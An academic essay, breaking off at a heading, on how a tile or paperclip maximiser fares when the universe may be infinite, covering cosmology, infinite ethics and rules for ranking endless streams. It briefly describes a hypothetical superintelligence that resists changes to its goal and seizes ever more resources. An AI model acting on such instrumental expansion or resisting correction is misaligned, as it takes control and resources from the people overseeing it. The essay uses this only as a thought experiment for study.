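# Counting goals in an infinite universe: what happens to an agent told to maximise a number

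## Counting goals and the ways a total can become infinite

A tile maximiser is an imaginary artificial agent whose only goal is for as many tiles as possible to exist. The tile stands in for any countable item, and in the better-known version the agent makes paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use such agents to think about what a very capable system would do with a goal unrelated to human welfare. They usually assume that the number of tiles is finite, so one more tile always increases the total. But cosmologists cannot rule out that the universe is infinite, and an infinite universe may contain infinitely many tiles before the agent makes any. If it does, the goal of "as many as possible" no longer ranks one option above another.

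The paperclip version comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He imagined a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists all attempts to change that goal. If programmers built such a system by mistake, he wrote, it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paper does not discuss infinite totals.

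### Why a finite count rewards expansion

Decision theorists describe an agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, giving higher numbers to higher-ranked outcomes. For a counting goal, the number is the count, so a universe with twelve tiles has a utility of twelve.

Agents seldom know exactly what an option will lead to, so the standard theory ranks options by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a factory on Earth would certainly produce 10^30 tiles, while a fleet of space probes has one chance in a thousand of producing 10^50 and otherwise produces none. The expected utility is 10^30 for the factory and 10^47 for the probes, so the agent launches the probes.

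The agent has a reason to keep expanding because no number of tiles is enough, and every extra tonne of matter can become either more tiles or the means of making them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. The model's universe consists of a number of regions, each in some state. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it picks the feasible strategy that makes that sum largest. Extra resources only add to the agent's options, so they never lower the highest sum it can achieve. The agent therefore loses nothing by stripping a region whose state makes no difference to its utility, provided the operation eventually yields at least as many resources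 as it uses (solar panels, for instance, take energy to build and return it later). It gains whenever its best plan for the other regions needs the resources it took.

The two authors assume that all the sets in the model are finite, "to avoid issues of infinite strategy spaces". This simplification is reasonable for their purposes, but it guarantees two things that can fail when the number of regions is infinite. With finitely many regions and a finite utility for each, the sum always exists, and with finitely many strategies, some strategy always reaches the highest value.

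A smaller target does not necessarily remove the pressure to keep using resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book about superintelligence, summarises his example of an agent that only has to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there are ten, and it always prefers this to stopping. Such an agent may use up endless resources, but its utility has an upper limit because it can do no better than be certain of success. The problem with infinite totals described below arises for goals with no such limit.

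### Adding to an infinite total

Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite collections by pairing off their members. Two collections have the same size, or the same cardinal number, if every member of one can pair with exactly one member of the other. Now suppose that infinitely many tiles already exist, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the agent makes 10^50 more. Give the new tiles the numbers from 1 to 10^50 and move every old tile up by 10^50 places. Each tile, old or new, now has one number, and no number is left over. The collection is exactly as large as it was before:

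∞ + 10^50 = ∞ + 0 = ∞

The same shuffle works in reverse, so destroying 10^50 tiles doesn't change the total either. Destroying every second tile would also leave it unchanged. This plain count is called the cardinal total. Mathematics has larger infinities, but the agent can't reach them, because each tile takes up some minimum volume and ordinary space has room for only the smallest infinity of such objects.

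Every option open to a maximiser in this position reaches the maximum, so it has no reason to prefer making tiles to stopping. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, drew the corresponding conclusion for moral theories that add up good and bad across the world, and called it infinitarian paralysis.

It might seem that the agent could avoid the problem by doubting that the universe is infinite. Let p be the probability that infinitely many tiles exist whatever the agent does, and let N be the finite number that would exist otherwise, which does depend on the agent's choice. The expected utility of an option is then

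p × ∞ + (1 − p) × N = ∞

for every p above zero. It makes no difference whether p is one half or 10^−20. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, runs the calculation for someone who is 99.99% sure that the infinite picture is false, and the remaining 0.01% is enough to swallow everything else. Only a probability of exactly zero would restore the ranking, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify one. Notice also that the size of p drops out of the result. An option with a 90% chance of an infinite total ties with an option whose chance is one in a trillion, while both beat any option with no chance at all.

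The calculation goes wrong in a different way if the agent has a net goal, such as whole tiles minus broken ones. If there are infinitely many of each, the total is ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value. Pairing each whole tile with one broken tile, so that they cancel, gives 0. Leaving out the first five whole tiles and pairing the rest with the broken ones gives 5. Pairing only the even-numbered whole tiles with all the broken ones leaves infinitely many whole tiles. Nothing in cardinal arithmetic makes one of these pairings the right one. Schwitzgebel points out that a small probability of an undefined total makes the whole expected utility undefined.

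So with a pure count the agent's actions tie, but with a net goal it may have no way to compare them. The difference matters when applying arguments from ethics, because a world with infinitely many joys and infinitely many sorrows raises the net version of the problem. Schwitzgebel does consider an optimist who assumes that good outweighs bad on large enough scales. On that assumption, every action has a total of plus infinity, so the actions tie, as they do for the tile maximiser.

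### Three sources of infinity

Infinity can get into these sums in three ways, and they leave the agent in rather different positions.

One way a total can become infinite is for an infinite universe to contain infinitely many tiles beyond the agent's reach. The agent can influence only a finite part of the universe, so its options differ by a finite number of tiles, and the distant tiles are the same under every option. Most people would probably say that the agent should ignore the distant tiles and look at the difference, but an agent told to maximise the total has to count them.

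A total can also become infinite because an endless future, or an endless supply of resources, is within the agent's reach. A machine that makes one tile a day for ever and a machine that makes two both produce infinitely many tiles, with the same cardinal count, even though the faster machine is ahead from the first day and its lead keeps growing. Ignoring a fixed background doesn't settle this comparison, because the part that differs between the options is itself infinite. The agent's choices may also determine whether the total becomes infinite at all.

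Whether physics allows such a machine is doubtful. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a study of the long-term prospects for life in an expanding universe, concludes that eternal sentient material life is implausible in any universe, though it leaves open some exotic ways around the limits, such as information passing into baby universes. A factory that has to run for ever would seem to face much the same limits. Schwitzgebel argues that after the heat death of the universe, when everything has settled into a cool and disordered state, particles will go on bouncing about and, given endless time, will fall by chance into any arrangement whose probability is not strictly zero. Tiles would then appear infinitely often without anyone making them. He adds that the effects of almost any action, even raising a hand, would ripple through that future, causing infinitely many events and preventing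 infinitely many others. If he is right, it is harder than it seems to separate a fixed background from what the agent can influence. He considers this cosmology physically plausible but admits that it is speculative.

The remaining source is a bet with infinite expected utility, which requires neither an infinite universe nor an infinite outcome. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent receives 2^n tiles if n heads came up first. The chance of exactly n heads and then tails is 1 in 2^(n+1), so each possible value of n adds half a tile to the expected utility. There is no largest n, so the halves add up without limit and the expectation is infinite. Schwitzgebel mentions a version of this bet in dollars that always pays an extra $1,000. It pays more than the original however the coin falls, but has the same infinite expectation.

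Ordinary uncertainty about the size of the universe can produce a similar result to a bet like this. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, discusses a prior (a probability assignment made before looking at the evidence) under which the probability density of a universe of volume V falls off as V^(−5/3). Every universe it covers is finite. Finding the average volume means multiplying the density by V, which gives V^(−2/3), and summing over all sizes, but this sum grows without limit. If the possible volume is capped, raising the cap a thousandfold raises the average about tenfold, however high the cap already is. An agent with this prior that expected a similar density of tiles everywhere would calculate an infinite expected count for each of its options, even though it was certain that the universe is finite. The paper stresses that this is only a prior and that an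 agent should act on its probabilities after taking the evidence into account.

### How far the agent can reach

The speed of light and the expansion of space limit what the agent can influence. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) sets out these limits under the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. The distances below are comoving, meaning that they use the universe's present scale and leave out its later growth.

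| Region | What it includes | Radius in billions of light years |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | Everything that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach | 16.5 |
| Observable universe | Everything whose light or other signals could have reached Earth by now | 46.4 |
| Eventually observable universe | Everything that an observer who stays here could ever see | 62.9 |
| Ultimately observable universe | Everything that travellers from Earth could ever see | 79.4 |

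The affectable universe is the region that matters for an agent making tiles. It has less than 5% of the observable universe's volume, and by Ord's estimate about three more galaxies leave it every year. Astronomers call its boundary the event horizon. Ord and an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put it at a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images are already beyond it. The boundary limits the agent in space but not in time, so a finite region of galaxies could still have an endless future. Ord notes that his figures would no longer apply if the expansion turned out not to accelerate.

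None of these spheres is the whole universe. Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue much the same outside them, and strongly suspect that there is no edge. *Exceeding Expectations* cites a 2011 calculation that the whole universe is, with 99% confidence, at least about 7.7 times the size of the observable universe. Its author knew of no cosmologist who had proposed an upper limit.

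### Curvature, and what it leaves open

The main clue to whether space is infinite is its curvature, which cosmologists express with the parameter Ω_K. If Ω_K is zero, space is flat and the angles of a large triangle add up to 180 degrees. If it is negative, space is closed, meaning it curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and has a finite volume. If it is positive, space is open and the angles add up to less than 180 degrees.

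Measurements of the curvature parameter, Ω_K, so far cluster around zero, the value for flat space. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds most of it compatible with this. The historical exception came from the Planck satellite, which mapped the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Its 2018 spectra, analysed on their own, pointed to a closed universe at more than three standard deviations (3σ). More recently, Omori, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SPT-3G D1*, used the South Pole Telescope to measure how matter bends this radiation on its way to Earth. Combined with other microwave background data, their measurements give an Ω_K of −0.0048 ± 0.0048, which is consistent with flat space. Adding galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) changes the figure to 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which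 is 1.9σ from flat on the open side.

Two earlier analyses of DESI data gave similar results. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) found a lean towards an open universe of 1.9σ to 2.4σ, depending on which other data were combined with DESI's. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a lean of 2.4σ, which fell below 2σ with a different statistical treatment of the microwave background.

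Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, left out the microwave background and compared DESI data with three collections of exploding stars. They got values of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, each roughly 2σ from flat. Both the values and their error bars are about a hundred times larger than those from Omori and colleagues. All three results rely on the same galaxy data, so they are not independent, and one turns slightly negative when Turner and colleagues leave out the nearer stars. Overall, flat space still seems a fair reading of the evidence, which leans weakly towards open space.

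A very small change in Ω_K could make space finite instead of infinite. If the true value were −0.0048, the central estimate of Omori and colleagues without DESI, space would be closed, with a radius of curvature of about 208 billion light years and a volume roughly 400 times that of the observable universe. It would have room for a huge but finite number of tiles. No measurement can show that Ω_K is exactly zero, and any error bar around zero includes closed universes that are finite and enormous.

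Space can be flat without being infinite. Curvature describes the local geometry of space, while topology describes how the whole of it connects. *Exceeding Expectations* notes that if we assume the simplest topology, in which any loop can shrink to a point, the universe is finite only if its curvature is positive in the everyday sense (a negative Ω_K). Other topologies are possible. In some old video games, for example, a ship that leaves one side of the screen comes back on the opposite side, so the screen is flat and has no edge, but its area is finite. A three-dimensional space can connect in the same way. Schwitzgebel's view that infinite space is the most straightforward interpretation of the evidence relies on the observed flatness, so it also requires the simplest topology.

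Observation could in principle show that the universe is finite. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* describes a "small universe", where light has had time to travel all the way round and astronomers could see our own galaxy as it was in the past. It is hard to imagine a corresponding discovery for an infinite universe, because every observation covers a finite region, and a large enough finite universe would look exactly the same from inside that region. Ellis and Uzan (2016) similarly conclude in *Causal structures in inflation* that the limits on what we can see largely prevent anyone from proving by observation whether other universes exist. Bostrom's judgement in *Infinite Ethics* that the world is "probably infinite" therefore goes beyond what curvature measurements can establish. He also called cosmology's conclusions tentative, and his argument requires only that the probability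 of an infinite world be above zero.

### Why the tiles may already exist

Infinite space alone does not make the number of tiles infinite, since almost all of it could be empty. Bostrom says that if there are infinitely many planets then, with probability one, there are infinitely many people. The same reasoning applies to tiles. Divide space into infinitely many regions of equal size, and suppose that each has at least some fixed chance of containing a tile, say one in 10^100. The expected number of tiles is then at least one among 10^100 regions, at least a thousand among 10^103, and so on without limit. If the regions are also independent of one another, there are infinitely many tiles with probability one.

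Tiles are clearly possible, since they exist on Earth. The fixed minimum chance is a stronger assumption. If the chance were one half in the nearest region, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the next and so on, the expected total over infinite space would be a single tile. Ruling this out requires assuming that matter and the laws of physics are similar throughout space, and the evidence for that comes from the part we can see. Tegmark (2007) gives a reason for caution in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*. Inflation, a very rapid expansion that many cosmologists place at the start of the universe, can stretch one small patch of space until it fills everything we observe, so we might mistake local conditions for universal laws.

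Independence is easier to defend. By Ord's figures, places more than about 126 billion light years apart share no causal past or future, at least counting from the end of inflation. An infinite universe has room for infinitely many regions that far apart.

Finally, the total depends heavily on how the designers word the goal. "Tiles that exist" includes tiles on planets the agent will never see, while "tiles that this agent has made" leaves them out, although the total could still be infinite if the agent has an endless future in which to make tiles. An infinite universe might well contain exact copies of the agent, but their tiles presumably would not count under the second wording if Schwitzgebel is right that a perfect duplicate of someone on a distant planet is a different individual.

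## Ranking endless streams without adding them up, from 1928 onwards

Long before anyone imagined a tile maximiser, economists had to compare infinite totals when they asked what a nation owes to an endless line of future generations, and control theorists had to do so when they designed systems with no planned stopping time. Both groups looked for rules that compare two endless streams directly, without giving either a total. In the examples below, a stream lists the number of tiles a factory makes each day, so 2, 2, 2, … stands for a factory that makes two a day for ever.

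The work began with *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it indefensible to give later generations less weight, though doing so would have kept the total finite. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, by the economist Zame (2007), quotes his view that favouring earlier generations arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

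Ramsey got round the infinite sum by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and adding up the amounts by which each moment falls short of it. Suppose a factory can never make more than three tiles a day. The stream 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, … falls short by two tiles on the first day and one on the second, three in all, while 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, … falls short by only two and is therefore better. But the method works only for streams that reach the maximum, or approach it fast enough. A factory that always makes two tiles a day and one that always makes one both have infinite shortfalls, so the method can't rank them. It also fails for a tile maximiser that can always expand, because there is no maximum to measure from.

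### Overtaking

In 1965 the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker each published a rule that compares running totals and so needs no ceiling. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) defines the two standard versions. X(N) and Y(N) are the numbers of tiles that streams x and y have produced by the end of day N.

- Catching up: x is at least as good as y if, from some day on, X(N) ≥ Y(N).
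- Overtaking: x is better than y if, from some day on, X(N) > Y(N). The two are equally good if, from some day on, X(N) = Y(N).

The streams 2, 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 3, 1, 1, … have running totals of 2, 4, 6, 8, … and 1, 4, 5, 6, …. The totals are equal on the second day, but the steady factory is ahead from the third day on, so it wins under both rules. Both rules also solve the simplest form of the tile maximiser's problem. The stream 2, 1, 1, 1, … has the same cardinal total as 1, 1, 1, 1, …, but the extra tile keeps its running total one higher every day, so it ranks higher under both rules.

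The catching-up and overtaking rules differ when one stream keeps losing its lead but never falls behind. The running total of 1, 0, 1, 0, … is ahead of that of 0, 1, 0, 1, … on odd days and level with it on even days. Catching up ranks the first stream higher, but overtaking leaves the pair unranked because the lead never becomes permanent. Neither rule can rank 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because the lead switches every day. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, ….

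An agent can also run into trouble when overtaking ranks all its options, because there may be no best one. Suppose it can spend any number of days, k, building machines and then make k tiles a day for ever. By day N, with N larger than k, it has made k(N − k) tiles. Building for one more day gives a higher total from day 2k + 2 on, so every building time ranks below a longer one. But an agent that never stops building makes no tiles.

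### Endless reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward after each step. If the program has no final step, its designers need to compare endless streams of reward, and there are three standard ways to do this.

The commonest is discounting. The designers choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

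where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. If no reward exceeds some limit R, the sum cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 per day, 2, 2, 2, … is worth 20 and 1, 3, 1, 1, … is worth 11.8. These are ordinary numbers, so the agent can multiply them by probabilities in the usual way.

Discounting makes the agent prefer early tiles, a preference Ramsey rejected. At γ = 0.9 per day, an agent would rather make one tile today than 37,000 tiles in a hundred days, so its goal is no longer to make as many tiles as possible. Discounting also may not keep the sum finite if output can grow without limit. If a factory doubles its output every day, its discounted output still grows by 80% a day.

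Another treatment is average reward, where the designers maximise the long-run number of tiles per step:

g = limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1))/N as N grows

Average reward gives early and late tiles the same weight, but no finite number of tiles changes it in the limit. An agent that idles for a million years (about 32 trillion seconds) and then makes one tile a second has an average of 1 − (32 trillion)/N after N seconds. This is 0.999 after a billion years, 0.999999 after a trillion, and exactly 1 in the limit. An agent that starts at once also averages 1 and, after the first million years, stays 32 trillion tiles ahead, but average reward ranks the two as equal. This brings back a milder form of infinitarian paralysis, because no finite delay or finite amount of destruction affects the ranking.

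The third treatment uses finer criteria to break such ties. Bias optimality first selects the options with the highest average g, then compares their total departure from that average, (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + …, which control theorists call the bias. If this sum oscillates, they take its average value. The agent that starts at once has a bias of 0 and the idler has a bias of minus 32 trillion, so starting at once is better. Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, requires an option to have the highest discounted total for every γ close enough to 1. Zame calls the same comparison between pairs of streams the "patient limit".

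These criteria fit together. In a system with finitely many states, the discounted total of a fixed policy (a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state) equals

g/(1 − γ) + h + a remainder that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1

where h is the bias. As γ approaches 1, the term with the average grows without limit and decides the comparison if the averages differ. If they are equal the bias decides, and if the biases are equal too, only the remainder is left. The table shows how the rules compare four pairs of streams.

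| Streams | Catching up | Overtaking | Average reward | Average, then bias | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2, 2, 2, 2, … B: 1, 3, 1, 1, … | A | A | A | A | A |
| A: 2, 1, 1, 1, … B: 1, 1, 1, 1, … | A | A | Tie | A | A |
| A: 1, 0, 1, 0, … B: 0, 1, 0, 1, … | A | No ranking | Tie | A | A |
| A: 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … B: 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | No ranking | No ranking | Tie | Tie | A |

In the last row, A's advantage in discounted tiles is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This is positive for every γ below 1 but tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the bias does not reflect it.

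Blackwell proved that an option meeting his criterion always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. A tile maximiser that keeps growing doesn't satisfy that condition. In the machine-building example, the best waiting time is about 100 days at γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 days at γ = 0.999. It keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so no waiting time is Blackwell optimal.

### Sites instead of days

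All of these rules use the order of the days. People and tiles scattered through space have no obvious order, so philosophers took a different approach. In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed principles for comparing worlds made up of "locations", which may be times, places, people or anything else that can hold value. Bostrom restates three of these principles, each of which requires the two worlds to have exactly the same locations.

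- Basic Idea: world A is better than world B if A is better on every finite set of locations.
- First strengthening: A is better if every finite set of locations has a finite expansion such that A is better on that expansion and on all further finite expansions.
- Second strengthening: A is better if every bounded region has a bounded expansion such that A is better on it and on all further bounded expansions. This applies only if the locations have a natural order, as times and places arguably do.

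The Basic Idea ranks 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, …, but it can't rank 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 3, 1, 1, …, because the uneven stream is better at the second location. The first strengthening can, because the steady stream has the higher total over any set of three or more locations, however we number them. This principle also counts an extra tile as an improvement, since the tile makes its world better on every finite set that includes its site.

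The streams 3, 2, 3, 2, … and 4, 0, 4, 0, … are each better than the other at infinitely many locations. Adding enough odd-numbered days to any finite set gives 4, 0, 4, 0, … the higher total, so the first strengthening gives no ranking. The second strengthening compares totals only over unbroken stretches of days, and 3, 2, 3, 2, … has the higher total over every stretch of four days or more. This works even if the streams have no first day, whereas overtaking needs a first day to start its running totals.

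Bostrom objects that all these principles only rank outcomes. Suppose an agent can make two tiles a day for certain, or gamble on a machine that makes three a day with probability p and one a day otherwise. It knows that three is better than two and two is better than one, but not how large p must be before it should gamble, because the ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is. An obvious fix is to calculate the expected number of tiles at each location and then compare the resulting streams. The gamble has an expected output of 1 + 2p tiles a day, so it is better if p is above one half. Goodman and Lederman discuss an assumption of this kind, under which two gambles are equally good if they give every location the same expected value. They describe it as strong, and it goes beyond the rankings themselves.

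### The extra tile and the rearrangement

The second strengthening has another drawback, which Bostrom illustrates with a hotel of infinitely many rooms. The equivalent with tiles is an endless row of shelves holding 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, one tile on every third shelf. There are infinitely many tiles and infinitely many empty shelves, so robots could rearrange the tiles into 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …. The row is now better according to the second strengthening, even though the robots have made no new tiles.

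This looks wrong for a goal that only counts tiles. If the tiles are identical, their positions shouldn't matter, so any rearrangement of a world should be exactly as good as the original. The goal also seems to imply that a world with an extra tile is better. Both statements are true of any count in a finite universe, but they contradict each other in an infinite one.

To see why, start with the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, describes a rearrangement that moves every 0 two places to the right, the first 1 one place to the left, and every other 1 two places to the left. The result is

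1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

which is the original row with one tile added on the first shelf. A rule that is indifferent to all rearrangements must rank these rows as equal. A rule that counts every extra tile as an improvement must rank the new row higher. No rule can do both, and the same argument works for any world with infinitely many filled and infinitely many empty sites. Goodman and Lederman trace this conflict to a 1995 paper by Luc Van Liedekerke.

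Moving only finitely many tiles causes no such trouble, because any large enough finite set of sites still contains the same tiles. Economists call indifference to these rearrangements finite anonymity. It is compatible with overtaking, and it may be all that an agent with finite reach needs, because such an agent could never carry out Vallentyne's rearrangement.

Philosophers disagree about which of the two principles to give up. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero argued in 2000 that only the pattern of values matters. They imagined a football team with one player for every whole number, positive or negative, where player k has talent k. If a trainer raises everyone's talent by one, the team has exactly the same talents as before, so they concluded that it has not improved.

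Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, defend the opposite view. They start with cases where sums are finite. An infinite row of empty shelves has a total of 0 and the same row with one tile has a total of 1, so the row with the tile is better. They then add a principle called Zero Independence, under which adding the same background to both worlds, location by location, never changes their ranking. If the background contains infinitely many tiles, both totals are infinite, but the world with the extra tile is still better because the ranking depends only on the differences between the worlds.

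Their argument is persuasive for an agent choosing between its own options. These share a past and the same distant regions, so it is clear which shelves correspond across outcomes. It is less persuasive for two unrelated universes, where we could match up the shelves in many ways and nothing about identical tiles favours one matching over another. But the principle requires the agent to care about more than the number of tiles. It has to compare worlds shelf by shelf, which isn't part of the goal "as many tiles as possible".

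### How far a rule can go without using the order

Goodman and Lederman look for a compromise by replacing indifference to rearrangement with a weaker condition, Permutation Invariance. Under this condition, if world A is at least as good as world B, it must remain so when both are rearranged in the same way. No site gets special treatment, but a world need not be exactly as good as its own rearrangement, so the extra tile can count.

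The catching-up criterion fails this test. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Swapping each odd-numbered site with the next one turns each stream into the other, so to pass the test, the criterion would also have to rank the second stream above the first.

Permutation Invariance also means that some pairs must go unranked. Amanda Askell's 2018 argument for this, which Goodman and Lederman set out, uses three worlds. In world A every odd site has a tile, in world B every even site has one, and world C is A with one tile missing. Swapping the odd and even sites exchanges A and B, so neither can be better than the other. A similar swap exchanges C and B, so the same is true of them. If every pair had a ranking, A and C would both be as good as B, and therefore as good as each other. But A has an extra tile, so it must be better than C, which means that at least one of them can't be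 ranked against B.

For worlds where each site holds one tile or none, Goodman and Lederman prove that a single most complete ranking meets the condition and treats every extra tile as an improvement. This ranking compares the number of sites filled only in A with the number filled only in B. If at least one of these numbers is finite, the world with the larger number is better, and equal numbers mean a tie. If both are infinite, the worlds are not ranked. When sites can hold several tiles, they get a similar result by adding up the differences, but this requires a further assumption about mixtures of worlds and fails if the number of different values is infinite.

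This lets an agent that can influence only a finite region rank all its options by the ordinary finite count, provided the distant tiles are the same whatever it does. Its options then differ at only finitely many sites. An agent with an endless future may face options that can't be ranked against each other, such as a machine that makes tiles on odd days and one that makes them on even days.

### Complete rankings and their limits

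Standard decision theory assumes that an agent has a utility function and can therefore compare any two outcomes. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a complete and consistent ranking of endless streams cannot satisfy finite anonymity, count every improvement, and be continuous all at once. Continuity roughly means that very small changes spread evenly over all dates never cause a jump in the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that even without continuity, no utility function that assigns an ordinary number to each stream can satisfy the other two conditions.

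A short proof shows that their conclusion holds even if every site has one tile or none. Suppose each site is given a different fraction between 0 and 1, with every fraction used. For any number r between 0 and 1, let W(r) be the world where a site has a tile exactly when its fraction is below r, and let W⁺(r) be W(r) with one extra tile. The extra tile must raise the utility, so there is a gap between the utilities of W(r) and W⁺(r).

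If s is larger than r, W(s) has all the tiles of W(r) and infinitely many more. If the extra tile in W⁺(r) lies on a site that is empty in W(s), we can swap that site with one that is filled in W(s) but empty in W⁺(r). By finite anonymity, the swap leaves the utility of W⁺(r) unchanged, and W(s) has every tile of the swapped world and more. The utility of W(s) is therefore higher than that of W⁺(r), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap must contain a fraction, but there are more numbers r than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

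An agent that can affect only a finite part of the universe can avoid the result by fixing a background and counting only the differences from it. Otherwise, it must use a different kind of number (hyperreal totals are one attempt) or do without a utility function.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings without a utility function exist, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, a mathematical assumption that lets one pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, working paper 2009, journal version 2010) shows what such a ranking can look like. An object called an ultrafilter sorts every set of dates into "large" or "small", and one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high on a large set of dates. For the two factories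 that swap the lead every day, the ultrafilter must classify either the odd days or the even days as large, so one factory ranks higher, but nothing about the factories determines which.

Lauwers and Zame independently showed that no method can avoid this arbitrariness. Zame proved that any complete ranking of the required kind is non-measurable, which means that if we drew two streams at random, there would be no well-defined probability that the first ranked at least as high as the second. Mathematicians cannot prove that such a ranking exists using only the standard axioms and the limited form of choice that covers nearly all of economics. Zame also proved that, even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly definable ranking can be proved to be of the required kind.

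Lauwers reached a similar conclusion using a non-Ramsey set, another kind of object that requires the axiom of choice. His version matters for tiles because it covers rows of filled and empty sites and requires less of the ranking. The ranking must treat infinitely many extra tiles as an improvement, but it need not do so for a single extra tile.

Zame's paper wrongly claimed that a ranking satisfying finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, found a faulty step in the proof and gave a counterexample. They group together all streams that are finite rearrangements of one another, then use the axiom of choice to put the groups in a single order with no ties. Almost every pair of streams then has a strict winner. The error does not affect Zame's results on measurability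 and definability, so although a complete ranking may strictly order almost every pair, nobody can write it down.

This means that any rule the designer of a tile maximiser can program lacks some desirable property. Discounting breaks finite anonymity, since swapping today's output with tomorrow's changes the total. Average reward does not change when the agent makes one more tile. Overtaking and the principles of Vallentyne and Kagan leave some pairs of streams unranked.

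### Comparing regions of space and time

Overtaking compares options along a single row, but an infinite universe extends in several directions. The usual way to extend the method to space is to draw larger and larger spheres around a chosen point and see which option has more tiles in every sphere beyond a certain size. Philosophers call this approach expansionism, and Hayden Wilkinson is among those who have developed it.

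Before applying it, the designers have to decide what counts as a tile's location, such as a moment or a shelf. Cain (1995), in *Infinite utility*, showed that one action can produce more utility than another up to any point in time and yet be worse for every individual. The same can happen with shelves. Suppose that in world A every shelf starts with a tile, but an expanding sphere of destruction empties the shelves it reaches. In world B every shelf starts empty, but an expanding sphere of production fills the shelves it reaches. At every moment A has infinitely many tiles and B only finitely many. But every shelf in A holds a tile for a finite time and is then empty for ever, while every shelf in B is empty for a finite time and then full for ever. A therefore ranks higher if the locations are moments, but B ranks higher if they are shelves.

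Special relativity adds a difficulty because observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and which events happen at the same time. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, an extended abstract for a 2018 philosophy conference, argues that expansionism can therefore rank the same two options differently for different observers. Leaving all such pairs unranked would make the theory much less complete. Calling them equal would make indifference intransitive, so A could be as good as B, and B as good as C, without A being as good as C.

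The abstract proposes to order events by the spacetime interval, a measure of separation that combines distance and time and is the same for all observers. Infinitely many points lie at any given interval from a starting point, so the proposal spreads value over regions in proportion to their volume in space and time. A larger or longer-lasting tile would then count for more, which substantially changes the goal of counting tiles.

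The proposal also requires the region within any given interval to have a finite volume, which appears to be false in the flat spacetime of special relativity. The region looks the same to observers at every speed, so changing to the points of view of faster and faster observers turns any small patch of it into infinitely many patches of equal volume, all inside the region. We can choose these patches so that none overlap, which makes their total volume infinite.

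The choice of centre, order and observer matters only if an agent's influence goes on for ever. If the agent's options differ by a finite number of tiles in a bounded region, any sphere large enough to contain the region gives the same answer, wherever its centre is and however fast the observer is moving.

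## The paralysis problem as stated from 2003 to 2011

The economists' rules compare endless streams, but a moral theory that simply adds up good and bad doesn't use them. In *Infinite Ethics*, which went through several drafts between 2003 and its publication in 2011, Bostrom found that under such theories it makes no moral difference in an infinite world whether we cause a genocide or prevent one. He concluded that a theory must avoid this result or be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a tile maximiser, but a program follows its specification however absurd the results. Its designers need to know which part of the specification produces the tie and what the program would do next.

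### The four parts of a goal

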